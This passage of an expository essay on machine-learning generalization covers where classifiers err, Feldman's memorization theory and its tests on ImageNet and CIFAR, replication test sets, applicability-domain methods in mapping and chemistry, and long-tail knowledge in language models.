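Simulations can show where thin data leads to errors, because the true label probabilities are known. *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* (2021) trained networks on pairs of simulated clusters and compared their predictions with the true probabilities. Most large errors occurred where training data was thin. But when the cluster centres were at −2 and 2, the error stayed low even below −20 and above 20, where there was almost no data. The paper concludes that thin data is necessary for large errors but not sufficient.

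The likely explanation is that a network extends the pattern it has learned, and sometimes the pattern does continue. If two bell-shaped clusters centred at −2 and 2 have the same spread, the farther right a point lies, the more likely it is to belong to the right-hand cluster. But if the left-hand cluster has a standard deviation of 3 and the right-hand one a standard deviation of 1, the right-hand label is more probable only between about 0.3 and 4.7. At 10, the left-hand label is almost nine billion times as probable. The sample contains few points beyond 4.7, so a network could easily miss this second boundary and wrongly assign everything beyond it to the right-hand cluster.

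*Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) reports two experiments that show the same contrast for networks that predict a number. In the first, a standard network learned a wave with a slight upward trend. Its mean squared error was 0.0002 within the range of the training data and 2.37 outside it. In the second, it predicted one air-quality sensor's reading from another's, and Nzoyem held back all the high input readings for testing. Its error on those readings was 0.23, lower than the 0.32 within the training range. The relation between the sensors evidently continued at high readings, which may also have been less noisy.

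A classifier can extend a pattern by giving every input the same label. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) tested genome classifiers on random sequences and on fragments of bacterial and human genomes. The farther these were from the training data, the more the classifiers assigned them all to one class, "Adeno". An unfamiliar input that does belong to that class is then labeled correctly only by luck.

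Many mistakes also happen where data is plentiful. Gogulapati's network had about 4,500 training photographs of each class, yet it recognized 97% of automobiles and only 84% of cats, which are harder to tell apart from dogs. It labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, and these 133 photographs made up almost a fifth of its errors.

*Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) found a similar pattern in a classifier of metal alloys, whose mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between classes. The median distance from the boundary, in the classifier's own units, was 0.75 for mislabelled alloys and 1.23 for correctly labelled ones. This favours the third position, that an input can be common and still have a label that the sample does not determine.

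### Examples seen once

A sample can also be thin inside the true distribution, where rare kinds have only one example or none. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier must memorize such examples to come close to the lowest possible error. He defines how far a training procedure memorizes the label of an example as

P(correct on the example, if trained with it) − P(correct on the example, if trained without it).

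Suppose the engineer's classifier correctly labels a photograph of a bent, snow-covered stop sign 95% of the time when the photograph is in the training set and 15% of the time when it is not. The memorization score is then 0.8.

Feldman assumes that each class consists of many separate kinds, and that a classifier often cannot label a kind correctly until it has seen an example. If a kind appears once in a sample of n, its frequency may be around 1/n, and memorizing its label will then help with future inputs. Or the kind may be so rare that it will practically never recur, and memorizing its label then barely helps. A classifier cannot tell which is true from one example, so if it ignores the very rare kinds, it will also ignore useful examples. The argument extends to some mislabelled examples, because the classifier cannot tell a wrong label on an isolated example from a right one.

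He calculates the added error for 50,000 kinds and a sample of 50,000, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind in the sample, and each of these kinds has an expected frequency of about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that guesses the label for these kinds is wrong nine times out of ten, which adds about 0.9 × 17% × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to its error rate. By Good–Turing, the missing mass is also about 17%. In this model, the best classifier makes mistakes only on the unseen kinds, where it has to guess, so its error rate is about 15%.

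The forty kinds that appear once in the engineer's sample have an estimated total probability of 3%, so getting all of them wrong would lower a classifier's accuracy by about three percentage points.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Retraining a network without each example in turn would have taken far too long, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100. They gave every training image a memorization score by comparing the networks that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

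Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorized training image substantially improved accuracy on one test image of the same class. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 2.9% of the test images, and 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100. Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. That drop accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point fall in overall accuracy.

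The strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, which reflect how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of these came from pairs of images showing similar-looking objects from different sources. Whether the classifier labeled these images correctly depended on having one similar example in the sample.

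They also took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then appeared to be memorized, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The full training had already moved the features of unusual training images close to those of ordinary images in the same class. An engineer who measures distances between the features of her training photographs may therefore not see which ones are isolated.

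Other evidence on memorization is mixed. Feldman cites networks that reached 99% accuracy on handwritten digits and 93% on house numbers with ordinary training, but 98% and 83% when trained with a privacy method that prevents them from memorizing individual labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further support from language tasks, where *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory, but finds it unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found that removing the examples with the least influence on their own labels hurt accuracy more than removing those with the most. Typical examples may therefore contribute more to accuracy in total than unusual ones. This does not contradict Feldman and Zhang, who compared unusual examples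 with a random selection.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, suggest that the value of memorizing depends on the size of the sample. They gave every training image a second, random label and trained an extra layer to predict it from the network's features. Random labels have no pattern, so the layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. After ordinary training on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Becker and colleagues then penalized the network for making this possible:

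- On the full ImageNet training set, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%.
- On small fractions of ImageNet, the penalty did not help.
- On CIFAR-100, it lowered test accuracy.
- On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the network could no longer recognize the rare classes.

This fits Feldman's theory, since memorizing matters most where the sample is thin. However, the penalty moved some of the memorization to earlier layers instead of removing it all.

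An example can be unusual even when its class is common. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) treats atypical appearance as the essence of the long tail, as with an oddly written 3 among thousands of ordinary ones. Class counts would not reveal such cases, but a density estimate might. In *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022), average memorization fell as the estimated density within a class rose, but it increased again beyond a certain density, where the examples came from a different group of classes.

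A classifier can also combine what it has learned from separate rare examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare features makes this possible. If the engineer has one photograph of a sign with a bullet hole and another of a sign covered in moss, her classifier might correctly label a mossy sign with a bullet hole, even though no sign in the sample had both.

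### New test sets for old benchmarks

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested a broad range of networks on new photographs matched as closely as possible to the original data, and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. If distance from the sample were the main cause of errors, the classifiers should have done about as well on the new test sets, which researchers collected in the same way as the old ones.

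The 2019 study attributes the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images in the new test sets. Another possible explanation was that researchers had used the old sets so often that they had unintentionally chosen networks to suit them. In that case, progress on the old sets should have brought little or no progress on the new ones. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 additional points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

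*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains how harder images could get into the new ImageNet set by accident. Both the old and new sets relied on *selection frequency*, the share of human annotators who agreed that a photograph showed a given class. The creators of the new set matched the old set's selection frequencies, but a few annotators give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would select a photograph.

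Suppose that 90% of people would select a clear photograph and 50% would select an unclear one. Ten annotators look at each photograph, and we keep those that exactly seven of them select. If 80% of the candidates are clear, people in general would select the photographs we keep about 76% of the time. If only 20% of the candidates are clear, this falls to about 54%, because most of the photographs we keep are unclear ones that seven annotators happened to select. Two test sets can therefore have the same measured selection frequency and still differ in difficulty. After correcting for this bias, the 2020 study estimates that only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remain unexplained.

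Both studies trace most of the drop to harder images, but harder images need not be farther from the training data. A photograph in which the goldfish is small and half hidden may be close to many others in the sample. The result is still awkward for the second position, because the creators tried to draw from the same source and a small flaw in the selection changed the error rate by several points.

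### Fields that draw the boundary routinely

Some fields have long required modellers to state where their predictions apply. In environmental mapping, researchers measure something like soil type at a limited number of places, then predict it everywhere else from variables such as altitude and rainfall. Meyer and Pebesma (2021) proposed a method for marking the *area of applicability* on such maps:

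1. Rescale each variable to the same spread, then multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
2. For a new place, measure the distance to the nearest training point and divide it by the average distance between training points. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
3. Calculate the same index for every training point, but compare it only with points in other *folds*, the groups that cross-validation holds out in turn.
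4. Discard unusually high values and use the highest remaining one as the threshold.

The weights in the first step make the distance depend on the model. If altitude hardly affects its predictions, a place at an unusual altitude can still be inside the area. The threshold marks how far from the training data the cross-validation error has been tested, not which predictions are correct. In simulations, Meyer and Pebesma found that the cross-validation error was comparable to the prediction error inside the area but did not apply outside it. The engineer could do something similar by grouping her photographs by town and holding out one town at a time.

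Chemists call the corresponding region the *applicability domain*. A traditional measure for linear models is *leverage*, which grows as a molecule's properties move away from the training set's average. The average leverage in the training set is p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of molecules. A common rule is to distrust predictions for molecules whose leverage is more than three times this average. With 11 coefficients and 200 molecules, the limit is 0.165. The factor of three is a convention, so the limit alone doesn't guarantee small errors below it or large errors above it.

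Another measure is *Tanimoto similarity*, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. If two molecules have 40 features each and share 30, their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6.

Similarity to the training data predicts accuracy better on some test sets than on others. *Hermes* (2026) tested a model that predicts which molecules bind to which proteins. It used four evaluation sets, three of which contained molecules with little similarity to the training set. On one of the four, performance depended strongly on how similar the binding molecules were to those in the training set. A simpler model showed the same pattern, so memorizing known binders evidently worked well on that set.

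The error at a given distance also depends on how developers tune their models. *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) grouped molecules from an outside dataset by similarity to the training molecules. Selecting models on an internal test set with more dissimilar molecules improved performance in the low- and medium-similarity groups, but not in the high-similarity group. An engineer who tunes her classifier by testing it only on clean signs in sunshine may therefore make it worse on unusual signs than it has to be.

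### Language models

Developers of large language models often do not disclose their training text, so outsiders cannot measure how far a question lies from the sample. Where the training text is public, researchers can at least count how often a given thing appears in it.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. BLOOM is now several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

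Frequency can affect accuracy even when a rule fully determines the answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. The rule was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how probable the correct answer was.

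But a model can still be right where the sample has few examples. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) had language models memorize pairs of items linked by an arbitrary symbol, then trained them to treat the symbol as a meaningful relation. A model could generalize from a single memorized association. There are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, so no collection of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of their sums, but a model that has learned to carry digits can add a new pair correctly.

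The three positions also give different answers to what "in-distribution" means for a language model. Under the first, a question is in-distribution if similar text is common. The model assigns a probability to any text, which can serve as an estimate without a separate density model, but that probability can be higher for a popular misconception than for an obscure truth. Under the second, a question is in-distribution if it comes from the training source, which is the mixture of web pages, books and other text the developer collected. A user's new question does not come from that mixture, even if it matches a sentence in it word for word.

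Under the third position, a question counts as in-distribution if the training text settles its answer. The sum of two 20-digit numbers qualifies, even though that question has probably never appeared before. People ask what a stranger had for lunch every day, but that question doesn't qualify because the training text doesn't settle it. This criterion is the closest to what a user wants to know, but it is also the hardest to check. An exact search of the training text would miss a fact stated in other words or in another language, and would not show which rules the model had learned from the rest of the text.
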